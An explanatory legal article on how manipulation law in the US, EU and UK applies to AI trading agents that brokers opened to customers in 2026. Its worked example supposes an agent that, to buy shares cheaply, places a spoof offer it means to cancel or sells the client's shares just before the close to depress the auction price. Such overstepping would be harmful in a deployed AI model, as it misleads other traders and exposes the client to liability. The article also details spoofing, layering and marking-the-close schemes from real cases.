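# What market integrity law implies for autonomous trading agents following client instructions

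## How an AI agent comes to trade for a client

An autonomous trading agent is software that receives a goal from a client, the person or firm whose account it trades, and decides which orders to place, change or cancel. In 2026 several American brokers began to let ordinary customers use such agents, some of which run on the language models behind Claude and ChatGPT. The much older law that governs their trading forbids manipulation, meaning trading or other conduct that gives a false picture of supply, demand or price. Under many of its rules, whether an order is lawful depends on why the trader placed it. When an agent trades, software rather than a person chooses the order, and the client who wanted the result may never see it.

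In this example, a client holds 30,000 shares of a thinly traded stock, where few shares change hands on an ordinary day. At noon the client tells an agent to buy 20,000 more by the close, as cheaply as possible. The highest bid is $10.00, and the lowest offer to sell is $10.02.

### The order book

Those two prices come from the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price on a trading venue such as a stock exchange. Suppose the book for this stock holds the following:

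| Price | Shares bid for | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | | 2,000 |
| $10.03 | | 1,200 |
| $10.02 | | 800 |
| $10.00 | 900 | |
| $9.99 | 1,500 | |
| $9.97 | 2,500 | |

A market order trades immediately at whatever prices are available in the order book. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order stays in the book until somebody does or the trader cancels it. Exchanges normally fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

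A market order for 4,000 shares would therefore use up every offer in the table, at an average of just under $10.04, and the agent must buy five times that many. It will probably do better by placing limit orders at $10.00 or lower and waiting for sellers, though it risks having too few shares by four o'clock. As the price moves, it will cancel some of those orders and place new ones. These cancellations are not suspicious, since far more orders on US stock exchanges end in cancellation than in a trade.

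Resting orders also influence people who never trade with them. Other traders and their programs read the book for signs of where the price is going. If the agent offered 15,000 shares at $10.04, the displayed supply would rise from 4,000 shares to 19,000, and a reasonable observer would guess that a large holder wanted to sell. Some buyers would lower their bids, and some sellers would cut their prices to sell first. The agent's own bids at $9.98 or $9.97 would start to fill. The large offer need not trade, because 2,000 shares are ahead of it at better prices and the agent can cancel it once the buying is done.

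Placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills is called spoofing. The client in the example never asked for it, but it would help the agent carry out the instruction. The 30,000 shares make it easy because, if they are in the account the agent trades, an offer of 15,000 looks like ordinary selling, and the account could deliver the shares if a buyer accepted.

### Who stands between the client and the market

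Up to four other parties stand between the client's sentence and the order book, and each sees only part of what happens.

The developer builds the agent, which includes picking the model, writing the standing instructions and deciding which tools the agent may use. The model maker trains the underlying AI model and so shapes how it tends to behave, but does not choose individual orders. The broker is the regulated firm through which the orders reach the market. It sees every order and cancellation in the account, can reject an order before sending it on, and decides where the order goes. Brokers often send a retail customer's market order to a trading firm that fills it directly, whereas a limit order priced away from the market is more likely to be displayed on an exchange. The venue has the widest view of the trading because it sees orders and cancellations from all the brokers that use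 it, but it cannot see what the client asked for.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* gives the most detailed account of which party holds which data. The retail broker wrote these terms for employees testing an agent before its release. In that test, Robinhood logged the tester's prompts and the agent's output, stored memory and actions. Anthropic, which made the model, received the prompts on its own systems, along with positions, buying power, quotes, order history, the results of simulated orders, and each order placement and cancellation. Anthropic therefore had nearly everything needed to work out why an order was placed. But its contract allowed it to use the data only to provide the service to Robinhood, which seems to leave it little room to look for suspicious trading.

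One party can fill two of these roles. A customer who connects a general-purpose AI assistant to a brokerage account and writes its instructions is the client and, in a small way, the developer. In the product those employees tested, Robinhood was the broker and also built the tools, skills and interface around the model. Robinhood said it was not the author of the agent's output because another company's model produced it.

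### The products of 2026

Robinhood (2026) opened stock trading to its customers' own agents on May 27. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application call functions in another company's software. The customer links an application such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok and puts money into a separate account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including order history, but can trade only in the separate account. A customer can hold up to ten individual accounts and trade the others by hand, so orders in the customer's name may not all come from the agent.

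Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools at a time when the service covered only stocks. Seven of them look things up:

- the customer's accounts
- portfolio value and buying power
- open positions
- live quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time
- the status and history of orders
- whether a given stock can be traded
- a company's ticker symbol

Of the other three tools, one simulated an order and returned any warnings, one placed an order, and one cancelled an order. None of the tools on the list returned the deeper levels of the order book, so an agent with only these tools would have worked from quotes rather than a table like the one above. There was also no tool for amending an order, so an agent innocently adjusting its price to follow the market would have had to cancel its order and place a new one each time, leaving a record of many cancellations.

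Customers did not have to approve each trade and could tell the agent to place trades without asking. Robinhood tells customers, "You are ultimately responsible for the trades your AI agent places", and adds that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. That fits poorly with another promise in the May announcement, that its support staff "can review exactly what you asked the agent to do" if a trade looks wrong. Robinhood did not explain how its staff would see an instruction typed into another company's application.

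The terms for employee testers go further. They name spoofing and several other kinds of manipulation, acknowledge that the agent's orders may amount to them, and make the tester responsible "regardless of whether you intended it". (A clause like that divides responsibility between broker and customer; it does not bind a regulator.)

On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app and need no outside software. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration in which the user chose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic and could cap how much the agent traded at a time. In this version, the agent must get approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Robinhood also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, but at the end of October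 its *Put institutional power to work* still listed them as coming soon. The employee version already had similar scheduled tasks, which could run as often as once a minute and place trades each time. Pausing a task stopped new orders but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

Customers who bring their own agents can now use them to trade options and crypto as well as stocks, according to the comparison site Finder. The agents still cannot trade futures or place options orders that combine several contracts. Trade approvals are not yet available to every customer with an outside agent.

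Usage figures can overstate how much these agents trade. Robinhood's figure of nearly 30 million a day counts uses of its tools, including quote lookups, although Roberts described them all as transactions. That is about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 customers who then had agent accounts. Finder gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trading, or about $8,000 per customer. In the summer, a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. The $200,000 stock order in the example is much larger than usual, although a much smaller order will move the price if the stock is thinly traded enough.

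Other firms launched comparable tools within a few months. The crypto exchange Coinbase released its version on June 11. It is a separate account with spending limits that an agent can operate from Claude or ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). At launch it covered derivatives as well as crypto, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets Users Connect AI Agents to Trading Accounts*. The brokers Public and SoFi built a different kind of tool.

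### Goals and rules

Public began rolling out its agents on March 31, two months before Robinhood, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. Its customers also type instructions in plain English, but the software then asks questions until the instruction is specific. If a customer types "Buy the dip on tech stocks", an example from Public (2026), the software needs to know which stocks to buy, how big a fall counts as a dip, which account should pay, and how much to spend. The customer reviews the finished workflow and approves it once. After that, under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the company makes trades without warning the customer or waiting for confirmation. SoFi's Composer, which SoFi (2026) announced on June 23, also turns everyday language into a strategy. Miczulski reports that it runs on rules the customer sets and can test beforehand.

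These are essentially trading algorithms of the older kind with an easier way of writing them. An older algorithm buying the 20,000 shares might split them into 16 orders of 1,250 and send one every fifteen minutes from noon to four. It would place each order at the best bid and switch to a market order if it had not filled after ten minutes. A person chose every rule. Anyone who reads the rules can work out which orders the program will send in which conditions, and can see that it will never offer shares for sale, because no rule produces an offer. If there were such a rule, an investigator could ask the person who wrote it what it was for.

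An agent given only the goal works without such a list. At each step, the language model receives the instruction, the results of its earlier tool calls and any memory the agent keeps, and produces the next call, which might request a quote, place an order or cancel one. It can sell at any step when the account holds shares. The same instruction may lead to different orders on another day or with another model, and nobody can determine those orders in advance by examining the software.

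The boundary depends more on the instruction than on the company. Robinhood's sample prompts include a plain rule to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. In its launch text, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, Public promised that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". But in its guide, Public suggests giving the agent a precise trigger followed by a broad objective, and leaving it to handle "the execution complexity", a phrase that could cover most of what matters in the example.

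### What a trader has in mind

Laws differ in the state of mind they require for liability. The table lists the usual terms, starting with the hardest to prove. In the right-hand column, a human trader is buying the 20,000 shares, by hand or with a program, when the 15,000-share offer appears at $10.04 and then disappears.

| State of mind | Meaning | The trader in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | Acting with the forbidden result as one's purpose | Placed the offer to push the price down, and always meant to cancel it |
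| Knowledge | Being aware that the result is practically certain, whatever one's aim | Had another reason for the offer, but knew it would mislead other traders |
| Recklessness | Departing so far from ordinary care that one must have known of the danger or ignored an obvious one | Had watched the program's earlier offers move the price and vanish, and left it running |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take | Never checked whether the program might place such offers |
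| Liability without fault | Answering for the result whatever one's state of mind | Took every sensible precaution and is liable all the same |

US securities fraud law requires a guilty state of mind, called scienter, which most courts hold includes recklessness.

When an agent takes the trader's place, it is hard to say whose state of mind to examine. The client wanted cheap shares and may never have thought about selling any. No one at the developer wrote a rule that produces offers, and the broker passed on an order that looked like any other. The agent selected the offer, for reasons that may not appear in its logs, but the law's categories of mental state were made for people. The US representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, what liability AI developers bear in such cases.

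## What counts as market manipulation

A court has to decide whether the trading was manipulative before it considers whose state of mind matters. American statutes ban manipulation without defining it. The Supreme Court came closest to a definition in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), where it described manipulation as intentional conduct meant to deceive investors "by controlling or artificially affecting the price of securities".

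Most of the difficulty is in the word "artificially", because all trading affects prices. Anyone who buys 20,000 shares of a stock with 4,000 on offer will push the price up, and will know it. But the higher price is accurate, because someone does want 20,000 shares. The offer of 15,000 shares at $10.04 is different, because it leads other traders to lower their prices when the person offering the shares doesn't intend to sell them.

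Neither size nor secrecy alone is therefore enough to prove manipulation. In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, repeated its earlier ruling that short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) is not manipulative by itself, even in high volumes. The court also treated iceberg orders, in which a trader hides the size of an order by sending it in small pieces, as lawful unless prosecutors can prove an intent to defraud. So an agent may split its purchase into small orders to keep other traders from noticing a large buyer. Splitting the order hides its full size but, unlike the 15,000-share offer, does not give other traders false information.

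### The American provisions

Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits trades that involve no change in "beneficial ownership" and are made to create a false appearance of active trading. These are called wash trades, and the same person really owns the shares before and after. The provision also covers matched orders, where a trader enters an order knowing that someone has entered, or will enter, an opposite order of about the same size, at about the same time and price.

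The paragraph requires a purpose, so it does not cover accidents. Suppose the client in the example sells 500 shares by hand from a second account while the agent is buying, and the two orders match. The client is on both sides, and reported volume rises by 500 shares with no change in ownership, but nobody meant to mislead anyone. The same goes for a self-match, when an account's order fills against its own resting order. If self-matches happen every day after the broker has warned the client, it becomes harder to believe they are accidental.

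Section 9(a)(2) also applies to genuine trades. It bans a series of transactions "creating actual or apparent active trading", or moving the price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. An ordinary large buyer has no such purpose and usually prefers that other traders not notice the buying. Investors who traded at an affected price can sue anyone who willfully took part in the manipulation.

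Regulators and prosecutors rely most on section 10(b), the U.S. Code's *Manipulative and deceptive devices* provision, which forbids any such device that breaks a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The main one, Rule 10b-5, covers schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and practices that operate as a fraud.

*Hochfelder* established that carelessness does not violate section 10(b). The president of a small Chicago brokerage had stolen money that customers gave him to invest. The customers sued the firm's auditors, arguing that a competent audit would have exposed the theft. The Court rejected the claim because words such as "manipulative" and "device" imply scienter. It left open whether recklessness would be enough.

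Four years later, in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court considered the case of a brokerage manager who knew that salesmen were making false claims about a company and did too little to stop them. It held that the SEC, like a private investor, must prove scienter under section 10(b). But it read section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, on fraud in the offer or sale of securities, as requiring scienter only under the first of its three paragraphs, on schemes to defraud. Negligence is enough under the second, on getting money through misleading statements, and the third, on practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser.

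That third paragraph is probably the nearest thing in American securities law to a manipulation ban that a careless person can break. But it fits the example badly, because it protects purchasers, and here the client is buying, so a misleading offer cheats the people who sell to the agent. If the client had asked the agent to sell 20,000 shares, and the agent had propped up the price with false bids, the victims would be purchasers and the paragraph would fit much better.

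Futures and swaps have their own statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, and their own regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Parts of the Act also cover sales of commodities themselves. A federal court in Brooklyn accepted in *CFTC v. McDonnell* (2018) that virtual currencies are commodities, so the Act matters for agents like those on Coinbase.

Since the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, the CFTC has had two ways to pursue manipulation under section 6(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act. Rule 180.1, a fraud-based rule modeled on Rule 10b-5, forbids anyone to use a manipulative device "intentionally or recklessly". Rule 180.2 keeps the older ban on manipulating a price. The law firm Covington (2016) pointed out that manipulation is easier to prove under Rule 180.1 because recklessness is enough.

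| Provision | What it forbids | State of mind in a civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(1) | Wash trades and matched orders | Purpose of creating a false appearance of trading |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates activity or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Exchange Act 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Scienter, which for most courts includes recklessness |
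| Securities Act 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in the offer or sale of securities | Scienter |
| Securities Act 17(a)(2) and (3) | Getting money through misleading statements; practices that operate as a fraud on purchasers | Negligence |
| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Manipulative or deceptive devices in swaps, futures and commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price, or trying to | Specific intent to create an artificial price |

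Criminal cases under any of these provisions are harder to bring because prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully. Congress has separately banned spoofing in futures markets by name.

### Artificial prices and the DRW case

To prove price manipulation under Rule 180.2, the CFTC must show four things:

1. The accused was able to influence the market price.
2. An artificial price existed, meaning one that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
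3. The accused caused it.
4. The accused specifically intended to cause it.

For an attempt, the intent and some act towards carrying it out are enough.

The test developed around traders who bought so much of a commodity, such as wheat, that anyone who had promised to deliver it had to pay whatever they asked. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, calls this market-power manipulation. It tends to leave a visible distortion. Smaller schemes often do not, and cases against them frequently fail on the second element. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), proof is especially hard in "micro manipulations", where the price effect may be brief or mixed with the effects of other trading. A case against an agent that moved a stock by three cents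 for a few minutes would be of this kind.

*CFTC v. Wilson*, which lawyers usually call DRW after Donald Wilson's trading firm, is the best-known failed manipulation case. In 2010 the firm concluded that a new interest rate swap futures contract was worth more than its listed price. Unlike an ordinary swap, the contract required the two sides to exchange cash payments, called margin, every day. When interest rates rose, DRW's side received cash that it could invest at the higher rate. When rates fell, it paid out cash but could borrow at the lower rate. The clearinghouse, which stood between the two sides and collected the payments, ignored this advantage when it valued the contract.

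DRW built a large position, but hardly anyone else traded the contract. The clearinghouse based its daily settlement prices partly on bids made in a short window each afternoon, and margin payments depended on those prices. From early 2011, DRW bid in that window at levels above the clearinghouse's own figure. Nobody accepted the bids, but the settlement price rose and DRW received margin payments.

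Judge Richard Sullivan ruled against the CFTC in 2018, after a trial without a jury, even though DRW could move the price and stood to gain from moving it. *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC* (Goelman, 2019) recounts that DRW also admitted trying to move it. But any trader could have accepted DRW's bids, and DRW believed it would profit if someone did. The CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial; if DRW's analysis was right, its bids brought the settlement price closer to the contract's true value. Without an artificial price, the CFTC also could not show that DRW had caused one. The CFTC argued, in effect, that a price becomes artificial when someone moves it on purpose. Sullivan rejected this because it would have merged two separate elements, intent and an artificial price, into one.

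The CFTC also failed to prove the fourth element. Clifford Chance's *US Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018) interprets the ruling as requiring the CFTC to prove an intent to create an artificial price, not just an intent to influence the price. Sullivan wrote that it was not illegal to be "smarter than your counterparties".

The decision leaves an agent in a thin market some freedom to move the price. If the agent raises its bid from $10.00 to $10.01 to attract sellers, it moves the price deliberately, but the client would be glad to buy at $10.01. That freedom doesn't cover the 15,000-share offer, because the client wants more shares and would be unhappy if a buyer took it.

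### When every trade is real

In open-market manipulation, every order is genuine and gets filled, nobody lies, and only the trader's purpose is wrong. American courts have disagreed for decades about how to treat it.

The case against punishing real trades made to move a price is that nobody has been deceived. Someone who buys a share takes on its risk and pays a price the seller accepted, and other traders correctly learn that a purchase took place. If purpose alone can make the purchase unlawful, an honest trader's liability will depend on what a jury later infers about the trader's motives. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a borrower accused a lender of selling shares short to depress their price, because a lower price would give the lender more shares in repayment. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia sided with the lender. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing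 Is Fraud* summarizes the ruling as holding that an improper purpose did not make the sales unlawful, even if they helped the price to fall. A decade earlier, in *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the Second Circuit had doubted whether buying shares solely to raise their price was a crime. The court assumed that it was, but threw out the conviction for lack of evidence.

The wording of section 9(a)(2) supports the other side, because it covers "actual" as well as apparent trading. Another argument is that traders who see a purchase reasonably assume the buyer thought the shares were worth the money, and that assumption is false when the buyer only wanted to move the price.

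The facts of *Phillips* test this argument. Neil Phillips, who helped run a British hedge fund, bought an option in 2017 for about $2 million. The option would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before expiry. In the early hours of December 26, while European and American markets were shut, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers were bidding. The first $25 million moved the rate from about 12.58 to 12.5675. Phillips went on to sell $725 million in less than an hour, until the rate touched 12.499, and then told the banker to stop and send proof of the price.

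A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud under Rule 180.1, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in September 2025. The trial judge had given the jury a test that is useful well beyond currency trading. A transaction is not manipulative if the trader had a legitimate reason for it and would have made it at the same time and in the same manner for that reason alone, even if the trader also hoped to mislead. It is manipulative if the trader would not have made it that way without the intent to mislead. Knowing that the trades would affect the exchange rate was not enough for a conviction. Phillips argued that only a trader with no purpose other than to mislead should be guilty, and that the fund had also wanted more exposure to the rand. The appeals court answered that a fraud conviction can usually stand when deception was one purpose among several.

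The jury did not have to find that the price was artificial, although defense lawyers had hoped after DRW that such a finding would be required. Clifford Chance had expected Judge Sullivan's reasoning in DRW to apply to Rule 180.1, while Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) called the point unclear. The facts of the two cases help reconcile their outcomes. DRW bid prices that it would have been happy to pay, whereas Phillips made no attempt to get a good price and ended up with about 9 billion rand that he did not want.

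The appeals courts in New York and Washington currently seem to treat a trader's purpose as enough for manipulation, if the government can prove it. Phillips asked the Supreme Court for review in *Phillips v. United States* (2026), and also disputes whether the statute covers trading abroad. Much of the proof of purpose came from Phillips's own recorded calls and messages, and few traders state their purpose so openly.

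### Marking the close

The last trade of the day matters more than most because funds use closing prices to value their holdings and lenders use them to value collateral. Buying or selling near the end of the day to affect the closing price is called marking the close.

The SEC's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm concerned trading around Nasdaq's closing auction, which fills orders that traders have asked to complete at the closing price. The firm, Athena Capital Research, was based in New York and managed about $40 million, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*. Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014) explains that Nasdaq published the imbalance between buyers and sellers in each stock ten minutes before the close. Athena placed an auction order to fill the imbalance and then took the opposite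 side in ordinary trading.

In an example of the scheme with invented numbers, a stock trades at $20.00, and buyers in the auction want 10,000 more shares than sellers have offered. Athena enters an auction order to sell 10,000 and begins buying shares to deliver. It buys 6,000 at about $20.00, then buys the other 4,000 in a burst during the last two seconds, which drives the price to $20.03. Because the auction price stays close to the last market price, Athena sells all 10,000 at about $20.03 and makes most of its profit on the 6,000 it bought earlier.

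The real algorithm, code-named Gravy, did this to thousands of stocks on almost every trading day from June to December 2009. According to the SEC (2014), Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds. Athena used other algorithms, called Collars, to get priority for its auction orders, and more than 98% of those orders were at least partly filled. In internal emails, Athena staff called the strategy "owning the game". The SEC found that Athena had violated section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, and Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

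Because the firm settled, no court ruled on the SEC's theory in that case. The federal appeals court in Washington did rule on it in *Koch v. SEC* (2015), a much smaller case. Donald Koch, an investment adviser, had a broker buy thinly traded bank stocks for clients just before the market closed at the end of the month, to raise the prices used to value the clients' accounts. The court upheld the SEC's finding of manipulation and held that the attempt did not have to succeed to be illegal.

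In both cases, people had chosen the timing and explained why in emails. If an agent chose the same timing by itself, there might be no emails explaining it.

### Signals and effects in Europe and Britain

European law relies much less on that kind of evidence. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers any transaction, order or other behavior that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behavior that secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to. Neither description includes the trader's purpose. A trader can avoid liability by establishing both that the reasons for the trade were legitimate and that it conformed with a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted, but regulators have accepted very few such practices.

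One of the article's examples resembles Athena's conduct. Buying or selling at the close counts as manipulation if it is likely to mislead investors who act on the displayed prices, including closing prices. The regulation also differs from American law on wash trades. An annex lists trades with no change in beneficial ownership among the signs of manipulation that a regulator should consider, so an accidental wash trade may need explaining even though nobody meant to mislead.

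Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU, but its courts had already dealt with the question of purpose under an earlier statute. The Court of Appeal's *Winterflood Securities Ltd & Ors v The Financial Services Authority* (2010) concerned a small company whose share price rose from about 2.5p to 11.75p in fourteen months. Simon Eagle, a stockbroker, arranged for clients to buy the shares on credit and sell them to other clients before payment was due, a cycle that could continue only while the price kept rising. Winterflood, a market-maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a share), carried out most of these trades, including 239 between January and July 2004.

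The regulator fined Winterflood £4 million and its two traders £200,000 and £50,000, although it accepted that it could not prove that any of them had aimed to mislead the market. They appealed, arguing that market abuse of this kind requires a manipulative purpose, and lost. Lord Justice Moore-Bick wrote that the test was "wholly objective" and required no particular state of mind.

Winterflood's liability was not quite strict, because the statute then in force also required its behavior to fall below the standard that a regular user of the market would reasonably expect. Article 12 has no such condition, so the judgment is a guide to how English judges think about purpose rather than a ruling on the current text. It should still concern anyone who carries out another person's trading plan, because Winterflood was liable for supplying the trades in a scheme that Eagle devised.

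These are administrative rules, which a regulator enforces with fines and bans. Under EU law, the maximum fine for manipulation by an individual must be at least €5 million. A separate 2014 directive requires member states other than Denmark to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. British criminal law, in the Financial Services Act 2012, also requires intent to create the misleading impression. An agent's orders might therefore lead to a fine in Paris or London even if no one has committed a crime.

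The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarizes work by law professor Tom Lin, who argues that American law struggles with software that trades without a culpable state of mind. Regulators can largely avoid this problem by applying the signal and price tests in Article 12.

### Twenty thousand shares in ten minutes

By 3:50, the agent in the example has bought nothing. It bid $10.00 and below all afternoon, and few people wanted to sell. It has ten minutes to buy 20,000 shares, so it starts accepting offers. The price climbs to $10.30, and the agent pays $10.15 on average.

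Under American law, this is execution, not manipulation. The client set the noon deadline, the agent tried to buy for less, and a buyer with that deadline would have made the late purchases anyway. The agent knew that these purchases would raise the price, but under the *Phillips* instruction that knowledge is not enough to make them manipulative. They also cost the client about $3,000 more than buying at $10.00 would have, and the client, who had asked the agent to buy "as cheaply as possible", did not want that extra cost.

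At the new closing price, the client's other 30,000 shares are worth $9,000 more on paper. Most clients wouldn't benefit from that gain, because the price will probably fall back in the morning. But a client would benefit greatly if a lender were about to value the shares as collateral and would demand repayment at $10.00 but not at $10.30. A client who chose the deadline for that reason, and would otherwise have spread the purchases over a week, is marking the close, even though the orders are identical to those of a client without that motive.

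To an investigator, bids earlier in the afternoon or a limit on the price the agent may pay would suggest a real wish to own the shares. Manipulation would seem more likely if the agent sat idle until 3:50, sent most of its orders in the last few seconds, or sold the shares again the next day. Phillips's fund, for example, sold most of its rand within days.

Taking "as cheaply as possible" literally gives an agent more reason to push the price down. It could place an order to buy the 20,000 shares in the closing auction and then, two seconds before four o'clock, sell 3,000 of the client's existing shares to the highest bidders. In the order book from noon, that sale would use up the bids at $10.00 and $9.99 and part of the one at $9.97. If the auction had enough sellers for its price to settle near $9.97 instead of $10.00, the client would save about $600 on the purchase. The 3,000 shares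 would sell for roughly a cent less than $10.00 each, which would cost the client about $33. This is the Athena scheme in reverse. Every trade is real, but a client who wants more shares has no reason to sell 3,000 at that moment except to lower the auction price, so the sale fails the *Phillips* test if somebody had that purpose.

Under Article 12, even the honest version carries some risk. A jump from $10.00 to $10.30 in ten minutes might count as an abnormal price, and other investors will act on the closing price. European regulators do not treat every large purchase in a thin stock as abuse, and the price did reflect real demand. But if a regulator decided the signal was misleading, the client would need to show both a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice, and a noon deadline would supply only the reason.

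## Spoofing and what prosecutors have had to prove

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010. Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act forbids any trading, practice or conduct on a futures exchange or swap venue that is, or is "commonly known to the trade as", spoofing. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". A trader who knowingly breaks the ban commits a felony.

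Under that definition, the offense is complete as soon as the order reaches the market, even if the price does not move and nobody loses money. Prosecutors have to prove what the trader intended to do with the order when placing it, and most spoofing trials have been arguments about that intent. The ban does not cover shares, so an agent that spoofed the stock in the example would fall under the general rules on manipulation and fraud. The best-known criminal trials concern futures, but the same kinds of evidence would matter in a stock case.

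### Recklessness and ordinary cancellations

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) interprets the spoofing ban as excluding reckless conduct, because the statute requires an intent to cancel. The neighboring paragraph of the statute, on trading in the closing period, covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly execution. So a futures trader who recklessly leaves an agent running near the close may break the closing-period rule, but a trader who is reckless about whether an agent places deceptive orders is not guilty of spoofing.

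Cancelling orders, even many of them, is not in itself an offense. The CFTC accepts cancellations that are part of "a legitimate, good-faith attempt to consummate a trade", such as withdrawing the rest of a partly filled order. The futures industry wanted firmer protection. One trade group pointed out that traders sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and cancel the rest. Another commenter wanted to exempt any order that other traders had a chance to accept, however briefly. The CFTC refused to create exemptions and said it would consider the market context, the trader's habits and how the orders filled.

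An agent could easily end up in this gray area. Suppose it needs 20 futures contracts and bids for 10 at each of four prices, planning to cancel whatever remains once it has 20. If it gets its 20, it will cancel half of the 40 contracts it bid for. But the client would welcome a fill on any of those bids until the total reaches 20, so this looks like a good-faith attempt to trade. It would look more like spoofing if the bids furthest from the market were also by far the largest.

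The CFTC also declined to require a manipulative purpose, and it considers a single order enough for a violation. On that view, an agent that placed a futures order it already intended to cancel, only to see how other traders reacted, would be spoofing even if it had no plan to profit from the reaction. Courts have been less consistent. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote in 2017 that a spoofing conviction does not require proof of manipulation. In 2025 it described the key question as whether the trader meant to cancel "in order to manipulate the market". The inconsistency did not matter in either case, because the evidence showed that the defendants were trying to move prices.

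### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, who ran a high-frequency trading firm, was the defendant in the first federal prosecution for spoofing. In 2011 Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of their trading in copper futures:

1. The program offered five contracts at 32755, above the market price.
2. It placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong.
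3. Another trader bought the five contracts at 32755.
4. The program bid for five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765, which made supply look plentiful.
5. Another trader sold it five contracts at 32750, and the program cancelled the large offers.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Over ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

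The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled a large order when a set time had passed, usually milliseconds, when any part of it was filled, or when the small order had filled completely. The small orders had no similar rules. When CFTC lawyers asked why, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

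The trading data fit this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Coscia used two order sizes and cancelled them at very different rates. A compliance director at another exchange testified that most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

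Coscia argued that the orders were real because other traders could accept them and did so thousands of times. The defense also called the ban unconstitutionally vague. It argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated Coscia from the rest. The court answered that his intent did. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a set level, may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the price gets there. Coscia never wanted the large orders to trade. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

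This distinction is hard to apply because Coscia's cancellations also depended on conditions. Those conditions revealed the scheme. The program withdrew a large order when somebody began to trade with it, but a trader who wanted the order filled would have welcomed that trade.

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, did something similar without cancelling orders so quickly. His software placed several large sell orders in S&P 500 futures at successive prices a few price steps above the best offer, a form of spoofing called layering. The software moved the orders with the market so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. On May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices briefly collapsed, it changed or replaced these orders more than 19,000 times. Sarao had complained in writing to a programmer that other traders kept filling the spoof orders. He pleaded guilty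 in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and prosecutors later charged Jitesh Thakkar, who wrote software for him.

### Fraud without a false statement

James Vorley and Cedric Chanu traded precious metals futures for Deutsche Bank and entered their spoof orders by hand. Much of the trading took place before the 2010 ban came into force, and the new offense had a five-year time limit. Prosecutors instead charged them with wire fraud, which has a ten-year limit when the fraud affects a financial institution. The wire fraud statute covers any scheme to cheat people out of money by electronic communication, so it could also apply to an agent trading shares.

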